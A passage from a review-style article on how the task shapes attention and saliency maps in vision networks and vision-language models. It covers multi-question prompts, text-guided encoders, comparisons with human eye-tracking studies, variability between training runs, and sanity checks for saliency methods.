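Suppose three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the question, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for the description. Dividing the first set by the second gives relative weights of about 0.83, 3 and 0.67. The first patch is brightest on the raw map, even though its weight is lower for the question than for the description. On the relative map, the second patch is brightest because the question tripled its weight.

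Because of the division, a relative map shows how the question changed attention but not how much attention each patch received. A patch whose weight rises from 0.001 to 0.004 gets a relative weight of 4, although it still contributes almost nothing. A patch that is essential to the answer can still score about 1 if the model attends to it just as much when it describes the picture.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, such as the name on a street sign. The dataset marks the location of the correct answer with a box. They divided the total relative attention in this box by the average for all boxes of the same size in the image. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models they examined, and it was similarly high whether the model answered correctly or not.

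The models often attended to the right place but still gave a wrong answer, especially when the relevant detail was small. LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7% of questions correctly when the box around the detail filled at least 5% of the image, but only 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5%. Accuracy on these small details rose to 70.0% when the researchers also gave the model an enlarged crop of the box. A model that attends to a sign still can't read its letters if they are too small for the encoder to represent clearly.

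The researchers then used the relative maps to choose the crop, without boxes drawn by people. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%, and on V\* from 42.4% to 62.3%. The maps evidently contained useful location information that was not reflected in the models' original answers. All the models in this attention study are now several generations old, and newer ones often process images at higher resolution, so the size of the gain may differ for them.

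### Several questions about one image

The rest of the prompt can also affect attention, including questions the model isn't answering at that moment. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, studied prompts with up to 16 questions about the same photograph. They tested 22 open models on 1,597 questions about 100 scenes, and examined attention in the 14 models where they could control which tokens could attend to which.

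When asked the questions together, each model corrected between 15% and 30% of the answers it had got wrong when asked one question at a time. It also got wrong between 5% and 31% of those it had previously got right, with stronger models generally making fewer of these new errors. The net change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 12.0 points to a gain of 6.3.

Guo and colleagues measured attention by comparing the weight in the target's box with the weight in random boxes of the same size. With a single question, the target received 1.75 to 4.01 times as much attention as the random boxes, depending on the model. After earlier questions about the scene, this ratio rose in all 14 models, to between 1.01 and 1.55 times its single-question value.

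A longer prompt might raise the ratio for reasons unrelated to the scene, so the researchers also put arithmetic and word puzzles before the question. The puzzles slightly lowered attention to the target in nine models and raised it in the other five, including all four versions of Gemma 4. In the smallest Gemma model, the ratio rose from 1 to 1.36 with puzzles and to 1.55 with questions about the scene, so more than half of the increase from scene questions may have been unrelated to the image. Questions about the scene still gave a higher ratio than puzzles in every model.

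Earlier questions might help only because their wording contains clues. A question about the colour of a boat, for example, reveals that there is a boat. To test whether this was the full explanation, Guo and colleagues blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image. The current question could still attend to both the image and the text of the earlier questions. Attention to the target and accuracy both fell in all 14 models. Accuracy fell by 1.77 points on average, and the models lost about a quarter of the answers that the earlier questions had helped to correct.

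Guo and colleagues infer that the tokens of earlier questions accumulate information about the scene, which the model then uses to find the targets of later questions. Earlier questions helped even when they asked about different regions. Among questions whose target overlapped with no earlier target, the share of corrected errors rose from 18.6% at positions 2 to 5 in the prompt to 22.5% at positions 11 to 16.

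Other questions also interfere when the model writes its answers. The tokens of the first question can't attend to later questions, but the tokens of its answer can, because they come after all the questions. When the researchers hid the later questions from this answer, the number of first answers that those questions spoiled fell from 127 to 61 across the 14 models, and the number they corrected fell from 53 to 24. The attention map for the same question can therefore differ depending on what else is in the prompt and whether the researcher measures attention from the question or from the answer.

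### The layer at which the task takes effect

Guo and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment on a few adjacent layers at a time. In 12 of the 14 models, blocking did the most damage when it covered layers around 30% to 64% of the way through the language model. Blocking only this most sensitive group of layers removed 14% to 34% of the corrected answers, compared with at most 6% of the answers that were right in both settings. Blocking the deepest third of the layers removed no more than 5%.

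These percentages come from at most 80 questions per model and are for the most sensitive of 12 or 13 groups of layers, so they somewhat overstate the peak. The peak's location is more convincing because it was similar across models.

The current question's own attention changed later. When the researchers blocked the earlier questions in all layers, attention to the current target fell most in a group of layers that began 3 to 11 layers after the most sensitive group. Two of the models also appear in the other studies, which allows a comparison:

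| Model | Study | What changed | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | Wang and colleagues | Classification prompt drew more attention to the object | After about 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | Guo and colleagues | Blocking reduced attention to the target most | 19–24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | Fan and colleagues | Open and closed questions diverged | About 12–22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | Guo and colleagues | Blocking reduced attention to the target most | 17–21 |

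The studies used different images, prompts and measures, and may number the layers slightly differently, but in all of them the largest changes begin near the middle of the language model or somewhat later. Averaging over all layers can dilute the effect, as it did for the classification prompt, but this doesn't always matter in practice. When Zhang and colleagues used relative attention to crop images for LLaVA-1.5, averaging over all layers worked about as well as using a layer selected in advance (55.5% versus 55.2% on TextVQA).

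### Encoders that receive the question

Several recent designs also give the question to the image encoder. In *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, a separate language encoder turns the question into vectors, and the image patches can attend to these vectors in every layer of the image encoder. At one billion parameters, the model scored 73.9% on questions about scanned documents, compared with 68.6% for a conventional model trained on the same data for the same number of steps. But it also performed well when the researchers replaced the question with a generic one, so part of the benefit may come from better encoder training rather than attention to the right region.

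Other designs adjust the patches' features instead. *iGVLM* (2026) summarises the instruction in one vector, which sets how much to rescale and shift the features in each block of a CLIP image encoder. *AdaLoop* also conditions its encoder on a single summary of the question, and adjusts every patch in the same way. A uniform adjustment can still change which patches attend to each other, because it gives some features more weight when the network compares queries with keys. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) feeds language tokens directly into the encoder and reports that this steers processing towards regions relevant to the instruction.

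Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, measured the effect of text on an encoder's own attention map. They took a frozen DINOv2 encoder with 12 layers and inserted six small attention layers. In these layers, the patches supply the queries, and the words of the prompt supply the keys and values. If Z is the patches' features and Ẑ is the output of an inserted layer, the features become

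Z′ = Z + tanh(α) Ẑ

The learned number α starts at zero, so the encoder initially behaves exactly like DINOv2. Training then adjusts α and the inserted layers so that the encoder can mark the patches a phrase refers to.

Ruthardt and colleagues joined four photographs into a mosaic, named an object, and checked how well the summary token's attention in the last layer matched the object's outline. Their score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 100% if every patch of the object ranks above every other patch. Over 363 mosaics, the steered encoder scored 50.2% and the original DINOv2 scored 14.3%. DINOv2 produces the same map whatever the prompt, so it could hardly have scored well on all the objects in a mosaic. The steered encoder had also learned to locate named objects, although its training didn't directly reward the summary token's attention.

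A retrieval test gives further evidence that the encoder uses the words it is given. The encoder received a photograph with a small added object, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen, and had to find another kitchen with the same object. It succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 43.7% for DINOv2. When the researchers named the wrong object, its accuracy fell by 48.3 points.

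## How people's gaze changes with the task, and whether networks match it

A person, like a vision-language model, can receive a written instruction along with a picture. Psychologists were recording how people's gaze responds to such instructions decades before these models existed, and some researchers now evaluate networks by comparing them with human gaze. Researchers have disagreed about how strongly gaze depends on the task.

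### One painting and seven instructions

Yarbus's best-known experiment used Ilya Repin's painting *Unexpected Visitor*, in which a revolutionary returns to his family from exile. The viewer studied it in three-minute sessions a day or two apart, once with no specific question and then with a different one each time, such as the people's ages or the family's wealth. According to a review, *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems*, the viewer looked at the furnishings and wall hangings when asked about wealth, and at the faces when asked about ages. Yarbus concluded that people look at whatever may carry useful information for their purpose. However, he presented these recordings for only one viewer and described the differences without measuring them.

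Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people. They divided the painting into seven regions, five for the people in it and two for the furniture and the background, and measured the share of time each viewer spent looking at each region. Viewers almost ignored the furniture when they had to give the people's ages, remember their clothes or estimate how long the visitor had been away. For this last task, they spent more than half of their viewing time on the visitor. When they had to guess what the family had been doing before he arrived, they looked mostly at the children.

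All 144 people received the instructions in the same order within a single session, and the question about the visitor's absence came last. By then they had seen the furniture six times, so familiarity may partly explain why they neglected it.

### Recovering the task from gaze

If gaze depends on the task, it should be possible to work out someone's task from their eye movements. Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012) tried this with people who viewed photographs for ten seconds each. According to Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun (2015), viewers had to memorise the picture, work out its decade, judge how well the people in it knew each other, or judge how wealthy they were. A classifier trained on features of the eye movements identified the right task 25.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Human judges who inspected the gaze paths also failed. The classifier identified the picture and the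 viewer better than chance, so the recordings contained usable information, but apparently not about the task.

Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, analysed Greene and colleagues' recordings with a different classifier and identified the task 34.12% of the time. They also recorded 21 people viewing 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, under Yarbus's seven instructions, and identified the task 24.21% of the time, compared with 14.29% for guessing. Kanan, Ray and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*, also succeeded with Greene and colleagues' data. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark (2014) modelled how gaze moves between clusters of fixations. Their accuracy on those data is the highest in a list compiled by Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data*.

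| Recordings | Analysis | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four tasks | Greene and colleagues | 25.9% | 25% |
| The same | Borji and Itti | 34.1% | 25% |
| The same | Kanan and colleagues | 37.9% | 25% |
| The same | Haji-Abolhassani and Clark | 59.6% | 25% |
| 15 scenes, seven tasks | Borji and Itti | 24.2% | 14.3% |
| Repin's painting, seven tasks | Fačevicová and colleagues | 51.7% | 14.3% |

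The later analyses show that the first failure came from the method, not from a lack of information in the gaze. Greene and colleagues relied largely on summary figures, such as the number of fixations, their average duration and the share of the picture they covered. A review, *The Changing Landscape*, describes an experiment in which the locations of fixations varied with the task but their durations did not. Borji and Itti added the density of fixations across the picture and the positions of the first five fixations.

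The high accuracy for Repin's painting is probably due largely to the use of a single picture with hand-drawn regions. A classifier can learn that viewers look at the visitor for a long time when asked about his absence, but that rule is useless for any other picture. The classifier also often mistook the clothes task for the age task, because viewers look at the people in both. Two tasks can therefore require different judgments and still produce nearly the same gaze.

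Some studies that decoded the task from gaze also changed what people were shown. *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements* (Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2013) classified tasks successfully, but the tasks included reading. Cole and colleagues object that lines of text themselves shape eye movements, so a classifier may be detecting the text rather than the reader's purpose.

### Where people look and what they use

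Gaze is also an incomplete record of the information people use. Gosselin and Schyns (2001) addressed this with a method called Bubbles. They hid photographs of faces except for small windows at random positions, and people judged a face's identity, its sex or whether it had an expression. Comparing the windows that led to right and wrong answers showed which parts of the face people relied on for each judgement, and these parts differed across the three judgements.

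Bubbles gives a more direct result than a gaze recording because it links image regions to answers. A person can look at a nose while also taking in the eyes and mouth. For networks, the counterpart of Bubbles is an attribution map made by altering the image, while gaze is closer to a map of attention weights. The comparison is loose because human vision is sharp only near the point of fixation, so people have to move their eyes several times a second, whereas a network receives every patch at once.

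### Four captioning models compared with 49 people

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, measured how much attention changes between two tasks in both people and networks. One task was to describe a photograph, and the other, which they call the social task, was to say what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The 200 photographs each contained at least one person. An eye tracker recorded the gaze of 27 people doing the social task and 22 doing the description task.

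Christian and colleagues built four captioning models by combining two image encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with two text decoders. One decoder was a transformer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that writes a caption word by word from a running memory. Both decoders weight the same 14 × 14 grid of positions as they write each word. The researchers averaged these weights over the words of the caption to get one map per image and task.

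They scored a model's match with gaze by correlating its map with each person's gaze map and expressing the result as a percentage of the average correlation between two people doing the same task. The average correlation between people was only 0.272 for the social task and 0.248 for descriptions. Between-task similarity in the table is the rank correlation between the two tasks' maps of the same image. The last column expresses entropy as the number of evenly weighted patches that would produce it.

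| Encoder and decoder | Between-task similarity | Match with gaze, social | Match with gaze, description | Equivalent number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 0.745 | 88.8% | 89.0% | About 195 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 0.767 | 81.3% | 82.5% | About 195 |
| Convolutional, transformer | 0.344 | 73.8% | 60.3% | 91–118 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 0.349 | 56.6% | 46.8% | 121–148 |
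| People | 0.658 | – | – | 18 (social), 26 (description) |

The models whose attention changed least between tasks matched human gaze best. The score mostly rewards capturing what people's gaze has in common across the two tasks. Because people's average gaze was fairly similar in both, a model can do well on both without adapting to either.

Two simple baselines support this explanation. The first was the average of people's gaze on the other 199 photographs, which contains no information about the photograph being tested and mostly reflects people's tendency to look at the centre. It scored 94% for descriptions, higher than any of the four models, and 74% for the social task. The second was an outline of the people in the photograph, which scored 98% for the social task and 80% for descriptions. When Christian and colleagues statistically removed the effect of people's tendency to look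 at the centre, the best model's scores fell from 89% on both tasks to 68% for the social task and 54% for descriptions. Models with an LSTM still scored higher than those with a transformer and the same encoder, although one of the four differences was no longer statistically significant.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The LSTM maps were almost uniform. A perfectly even map gives each of the 196 patches 0.51% of the weight. The reported entropy is about 99.9% of the maximum, which implies that shifting roughly 5% of the weight would make a typical LSTM map completely even. These maps can still score well because rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches. Averaging over the words of a caption may also hide a sharper focus on single words. Even so, the averaged maps for both tasks barely favor any patch over another, so their high similarity is unremarkable.

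Christian and colleagues point out that a diffuse map may also have an advantage when compared with gaze. People explore a new scene before they know what to write about, and a map that covers most of the image includes some of the places they look while exploring. But smoothness alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the four models stayed in the same order when the researchers blurred each model's maps by the amount that worked best for it.

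The low similarity in the transformer decoders is harder to attribute to the task, because the models were trained further between the two sets of maps. Every model first learned to describe photographs from about 414,000 captions, then trained on 3,299 captions for the social task. The description maps come from before this second stage and the social maps from after it. Further training can alter a map even when the task stays the same, as happened with the chest X-ray networks. All four models went through the same two stages, so the schedule alone can't explain why the decoders differ, but transformer attention may change more during training. Training the models further on descriptions instead of social captions would have shown how much their attention changes when the task stays the same.

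Each transformer decoder also has 32 heads, and the researchers chose the one that best matched gaze. The similarity of about 0.34 or 0.35 is therefore for that head, not the whole decoder. This choice favoured the transformers on similarity to gaze, but they still scored lower than the LSTMs. The transformers are also larger, with four layers and about 27 million parameters, while the LSTMs have one layer and 14 to 21 million parameters.

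The human figure of 0.658 may also overstate how similar one person's gaze would be across tasks, because it compares group averages. Averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, which raises the correlation. Two individuals doing the same task correlated at only about 0.25, and two doing different tasks would presumably correlate less. Compared with single viewers, even the transformer maps might look stable. The experiment can't settle this, since nobody performed both tasks. It is therefore fairly clear which kind of decoder changes more with the task, but not whether one kind changes less than a person's gaze and the other more.

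### Searching a scene and viewing it freely

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a model's attention map fits people's gaze on each task better when the model is given that task's instruction. This is stricter than checking whether the map matches gaze on both tasks, which a map that never changes could do. The study used 4,887 everyday scenes with publicly available gaze data from two groups of ten people. One group searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle or a stop sign, and the other viewed it freely in preparation for a memory test.

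Zhang gave the scenes to two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B. For the search task, Zhang told the models to point to the target if it was clearly visible, and otherwise to list all the places they would examine before deciding. For free viewing, Zhang asked them for the places they would naturally look at while studying the image. The models replied with coordinates. Zhang collected 20 replies per image and prompt, kept up to five points from each and blurred them into a map.

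In a second analysis, Zhang built maps from attention weights inside the language model. The table gives the average correlation of each kind of map with human gaze.

| Model and source of map | Target | Search map, search gaze | Search map, free gaze | Free map, free gaze | Free map, search gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, named points | Present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, named points | Present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
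| Qwen, named points | Absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, named points | Absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, attention weights | Present | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, attention weights | Present | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, attention weights | Absent | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma, attention weights | Absent | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In every row, each map fits the gaze from its own task better than the gaze from the other task. The correlations are highest when the target is visible. These are the least surprising, because people look at the target and the prompt tells the model to point at it, so the model has to do little more than find an object such as a stop sign to match their gaze.

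The scenes without the target are more revealing, because the model has to infer where such an object might be. Targets in the search dataset were chosen to suit the scene, such as a sink in a kitchen, so that viewers couldn't rule them out at a glance. For a buffet scene with no bottle, Qwen's written reasoning covered places near the table and behind the dishes. Its search points correlated at 0.45 with people's gaze during search and 0.19 with their gaze during free viewing.

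Zhang also subtracted the free-viewing map from the search map for each scene to isolate the change between tasks, then compared each model's change with the human change. In scenes without the target, the correlation was 0.31 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma, and it was positive in 92% and 87% of scenes, respectively. In scenes with a visible target, the correlation rose to 0.53 for Qwen and 0.49 for Gemma.

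DeepGaze II, a network trained on human gaze, had earlier scored 0.46 for free viewing on the same data, but only 0.30 for search when the target was absent and 0.24 when it was present. Qwen did about as well on free viewing and much better on search, without being trained specifically to predict gaze. A network trained on gaze from these datasets outperformed both networks on free viewing (0.59) and on search when the target was absent (0.54).

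### Named points and internal weights

The points a model lists are part of its output, not a record of which patches it weighted while processing the image. A model can learn from text and images where people usually look for bottles and repeat that when asked. Zhang notes that, in scenes without the target, Qwen often concluded that the object was absent before listing places where it might be. In those cases, the list can't show which regions led to the conclusion. The order of the points was also almost unrelated to the order in which people searched.

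The maps from attention weights partly address this objection, and they show the same crossover. When the target is absent, however, their match with search gaze falls from 0.45 to 0.21 for Qwen and from 0.40 to 0.15 for Gemma. In that case, Qwen's attention weights from the search task match search gaze only slightly better than free-viewing gaze.

Zhang also extracted the weights differently for the two tasks, which further complicates the comparison. The search maps came from the word for the target, and the free-viewing maps from the word "remember". In both cases, Zhang subtracted the attention of the rest of the prompt. For search, Zhang used layers 26 to 44 of Qwen and layers 4 to 12 of Gemma, but for free viewing, only layer 24 of Qwen and layer 29 of Gemma. Zhang chose the layers based on how well each one's weights fitted gaze in 54 pilot images, which were excluded from the main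 analysis.

This procedure shows that the models contain weights that match each kind of gaze, but it doesn't isolate the instruction's effect on any one layer. The word "bottle" might draw attention to the same places in a prompt that didn't ask for a search, and two layers can have different maps under a single prompt. Comparing the same layers and an equivalent word across both prompts would measure the change more cleanly.

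### The training objective also affects the match

A network's attention can resemble human gaze without the network receiving any instruction. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) compared the attention of vision transformers with eye-tracking data. According to Christian and colleagues' summary, attention resembled human gaze after self-supervised training, which needs no labels, but not when the same architecture was trained to classify labelled images. This fits the earlier finding that supervised networks often have scattered attention maps in their late layers, while the attention of self-supervised networks such as DINO tends to follow the main object.

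The result is further evidence that the training objective influences attention, but it doesn't show that self-supervised networks attend to objects for the same reasons people do. These networks are trained to produce matching outputs for two crops of an image, which is not why people look at pictures. The objective may favour objects for reasons unrelated to human viewing, and objects also attract people's eyes. In He and colleagues' experiment on VGG-16, by contrast, the network was explicitly trained to predict gaze, and it came to respond more to the heads people look at.

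### Human-like maps and faithful maps

Researchers sometimes treat human gaze as the correct answer for where a network should attend. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2019) describes gaze as a possible "ground truth" and tests the idea on three tasks. Networks with more human-like attention did better at outlining the most prominent object in an image and at fine-grained classification. Making attention imitate people's gaze brought little improvement in recognising actions in videos. Gaze can therefore be a useful training signal for some tasks, but higher accuracy doesn't establish that an attention map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the output depends on.

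In the captioning experiment, some maps matched people's gaze without showing that a network gave more weight to the same regions. When people described photographs, the average of gaze on other photographs matched where they looked better than any of the four models did, even though that average doesn't come from a network. The LSTM maps also matched gaze well, although the decoder gave the regions people looked at hardly more weight than the rest of the image.

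A faithful map can also match gaze badly. Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on. A faithful map would mark the grass, while most people would look at the cow. Training the network's attention to imitate gaze would improve the match, but information about the grass could still reach the output through the features of the patches that show the cow. Replacing the grass with sand and checking whether the answer changes would reveal this reliance on grass, which a comparison with gaze could miss.

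## Separating the effect of the task from other causes of difference

To attribute a difference between attention maps to the task, researchers need to show that maps from different tasks differ more than maps from networks trained for the same task. Many studies, including Poplin and colleagues' work on retinal photographs, can't show this because the researchers trained only one network per task.

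### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher trains an architecture five times to predict age and five times to predict sex, using the same photographs but different random starting values for each run. The researcher then computes the correlation between the maps of every pair of networks, averaged over the test images. The five networks for each task form ten pairs, so there are 20 same-task pairs. Pairing each age network with each sex network gives 25 between-task pairs.

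Suppose the between-task pairs have an average correlation of 0.60. If the same-task pairs average 0.85, changing the task changed the maps far more than retraining did. If they average 0.62, retraining on the same labels changed the maps almost as much as changing the labels, so the task made almost no difference. A researcher who trained only one network per task would get about 0.60 in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

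A permutation test shows whether the gap between the two averages could be due to chance. The researcher ignores which task each network was trained on, divides the ten networks into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways, and recalculates the gap each time. If the task has no effect, the real division shouldn't stand out from the rest. If the real division gives the largest gap, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three runs per task, there are only ten divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, however different the maps look. With four, there are 35 divisions and the minimum is about 0.03.

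The test reshuffles networks rather than pairs because each network belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Adding thousands of test images makes the comparison of these ten networks more precise, but doesn't help much in predicting how an eleventh would turn out.

One task can also have less stable maps than the other. Suppose the age maps correlate at 0.90 from run to run and the sex maps at 0.30, an average of 0.60. If both tasks had the same typical map and differed only in how much their runs varied around it, the expected between-task correlation would be about √(0.90 × 0.30) = 0.52. The gap between 0.60 and 0.52 could produce a low p-value even though both tasks favour the same regions on average. Reporting the same-task correlation separately for each task reveals this problem.

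### How much maps vary between runs

Networks trained on the same task can produce different saliency maps, and published measurements of this variation differ widely. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues independently trained two copies of Inception-v3 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The two copies produced considerably different maps of the same X-rays with every mapping method the researchers tried.

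Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, also used chest X-rays and changed only details such as the random initialization or the order of the training images. The consistency of the maps averaged about 33%, in a score based on whether a classifier can tell which run a map came from. This is a much stricter criterion than correlation, because two sets of maps can correlate closely and still differ in some small, regular way that a classifier detects.

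Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found much higher agreement. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that people had rated for how authentic they looked. For each of six pretrained networks, they trained a small add-on network ten times to predict the ratings, with a new random start and a new division of the images each time. They then compared the Grad-CAM maps from the ten runs:

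| Pretrained network | Correlation of predictions | Correlation of maps | Overlap of the top 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| ResNet152 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG16 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| VGG19 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The high correlations are less surprising because the pretrained networks were frozen. For a given image, Grad-CAM therefore added up the same feature maps in every run, and only the weights it gave them could change. Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that the figures describe the stability of the add-on network, not of the whole architecture. The chest X-ray figures may therefore be a better guide for studies that retrain entire networks.

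The table also shows that stable predictions don't guarantee stable maps. DenseNet161's predictions agreed between runs about as well as ResNet152's, but the brightest regions of its maps overlapped much less.

The type of map can also cause differences. Trofimova and colleagues trained five copies of their retinal-age transformer, each on a different part of the data. The saliency maps were highly consistent across the copies, while the attention maps from the same networks varied more. The saliency maps marked the macula, and the attention maps marked the area around it. The maps shown in the paper are averages over thousands of eyes, so maps of single images probably vary more.

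### Different architectures trained on the same labels

The effect of a change in architecture can also be mistaken for an effect of the task. *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained three convolutional architectures on retinal photographs of people with type 2 diabetes. Each network made three predictions from shared features: whether the patient had high HbA1c, a kidney abnormality, or abnormalities in at least two organ systems.

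In their examples, EfficientNet-B3's maps mostly marked the blood vessels, ConvNeXt-Tiny's the fovea, and ResNet-50's the optic disc. EfficientNet-B3 marked the vessels for both HbA1c and multiple organ systems, and ConvNeXt-Tiny marked the fovea for both kidney abnormalities and multiple organ systems. The architecture could therefore explain the whole difference between EfficientNet-B3's map for HbA1c and ResNet-50's map for kidney abnormalities, though someone comparing the two maps might conclude that the tasks depend on different parts of the retina.

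However, these networks had learned very little. For multiple organ systems, their AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. ConvNeXt-Tiny assigned the same label to every test photograph on each task. Wang and colleagues drew maps for positive cases that a network had classified correctly, but a network that labels everyone as positive classifies every positive case correctly. They also used a single random seed, so part of the difference between architectures could be variation between training runs on the same task.

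Hiding parts of the photographs gave results that disagreed with the maps. For kidney abnormalities, the maps from ResNet-50, the main model for these analyses, had highlighted the optic disc, but covering the disc had minimal effect. Covering the vessels lowered the AUC from 0.665 to 0.610.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also found weak agreement between architectures trained on the same ratings. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures agreed only moderately. When the researchers masked small squares of the image and measured the change in output, the average correlation was close to zero for every pair of architectures except the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35. Of the five methods that Arun and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM produced the most similar maps across architectures. A study of the task's effect therefore needs to keep both the architecture and the mapping method fixed.

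### Maps that ignore what the network learned

Maps can also mislead by looking alike when the networks work differently. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to detect mapping methods prone to this error. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a second copy of the network on randomly shuffled labels. That copy can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of the copy trained on the correct labels.

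The shuffled-label test compares two tasks on the same images, one of which is meaningless. A method that gives the same map for both is unlikely to reveal a subtler change of task, such as from predicting age to predicting sex.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, the technique that gave nearly identical pictures for the cat and the dog, produced the same maps even after all the weights were randomized. Its maps did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit and looked plausible.

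Integrated gradients is a method that multiplies gradients by the pixel values of the image. Because the image is part of the calculation, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. Rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero when they kept the signs. So whether two networks appear to agree can depend on whether the comparison uses absolute values.

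Adebayo and colleagues use a network that sums the outputs of a single convolutional layer to explain why the outlines persist. The gradient at each pixel depends on which of the nine nearest positions in the layer are active. That pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so the gradient map traces edges whatever the network has learned. An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produces very similar pictures.

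A method that passes these tests on one set of images may fail them on another. When Arun and colleagues repeated the tests on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM maps again changed clearly, but plain gradient maps did not degrade significantly.

### A reply about the choice of images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed sanity checks because of the images used. A picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit just as a trained one should. Their saliency maps can then match even if the mapping method works properly.

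They describe this as confounding, since the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses for the maps. Their revised test measures the effect of training on the map of an image x over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map from a network trained for task t, S(x; M′) is the map from an untrained network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like x belongs to task t. The original test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

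Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify what had been added, and both reached 99% accuracy. Saliency maps made with either plain gradients or guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another experiment, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the correct label. The maps covered both photographs before fine-tuning and only the relevant one afterwards.

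The digit experiment is unusually clear evidence that changing the task can change which regions a map highlights, because both tasks used the same architecture and images, and the researchers knew which object each task required. But they show example pictures from one network per task and don't measure how similar the maps are.

The experiments show that the choice of images can hide an effect of the task. If every photograph contains a single object in the middle, two tasks that depend on that object will produce similar maps with any method. The experiments don't establish that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where its maps may still look the same whether or not the network has been trained.

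### Similar maps for different answers

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether mapping methods produce different maps for two possible answers from the same network. For each photograph, they made one map for the network's top prediction and one for its second choice, then calculated the share of the brightest 5% of pixels that the two maps had in common. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

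On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM passed the test with DenseNet-201 but failed it with ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. The method may not be at fault, because a network's top two predictions are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and the network may use the same part of the dog to identify both. The test can't distinguish this case from one where the map doesn't depend on the prediction.

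DenseNet's good results depended on which layer the maps came from. When Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM and three other methods went from passing to failing, even though the network and its answers were the same. In the convolutional layer, fewer than 20 feature channels were active for a typical class, and these channels varied between classes. In the normalisation layer, nearly all the channels were active for every class, so the maps for different classes were much more alike.

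The researchers' own method, also called CASE, passed with all four networks. It takes the gradient γ for the chosen class and the average gradient γ̄ for the three classes the network most often confuses with it, and removes the part they share:

γ⊥ = γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄

If γ is (3, 1) and γ̄ is (2, 0), only (0, 1) remains. The large shared component disappears, and the small distinctive one determines the map. This helps show what separates two answers, but it would be a misleading measure of how similar two tasks are, because it discards much of what they share. With VGG-19, hiding the pixels that CASE marked also lowered the network's confidence less than hiding those marked by three of the older methods.

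### Regions that attract attention under every task

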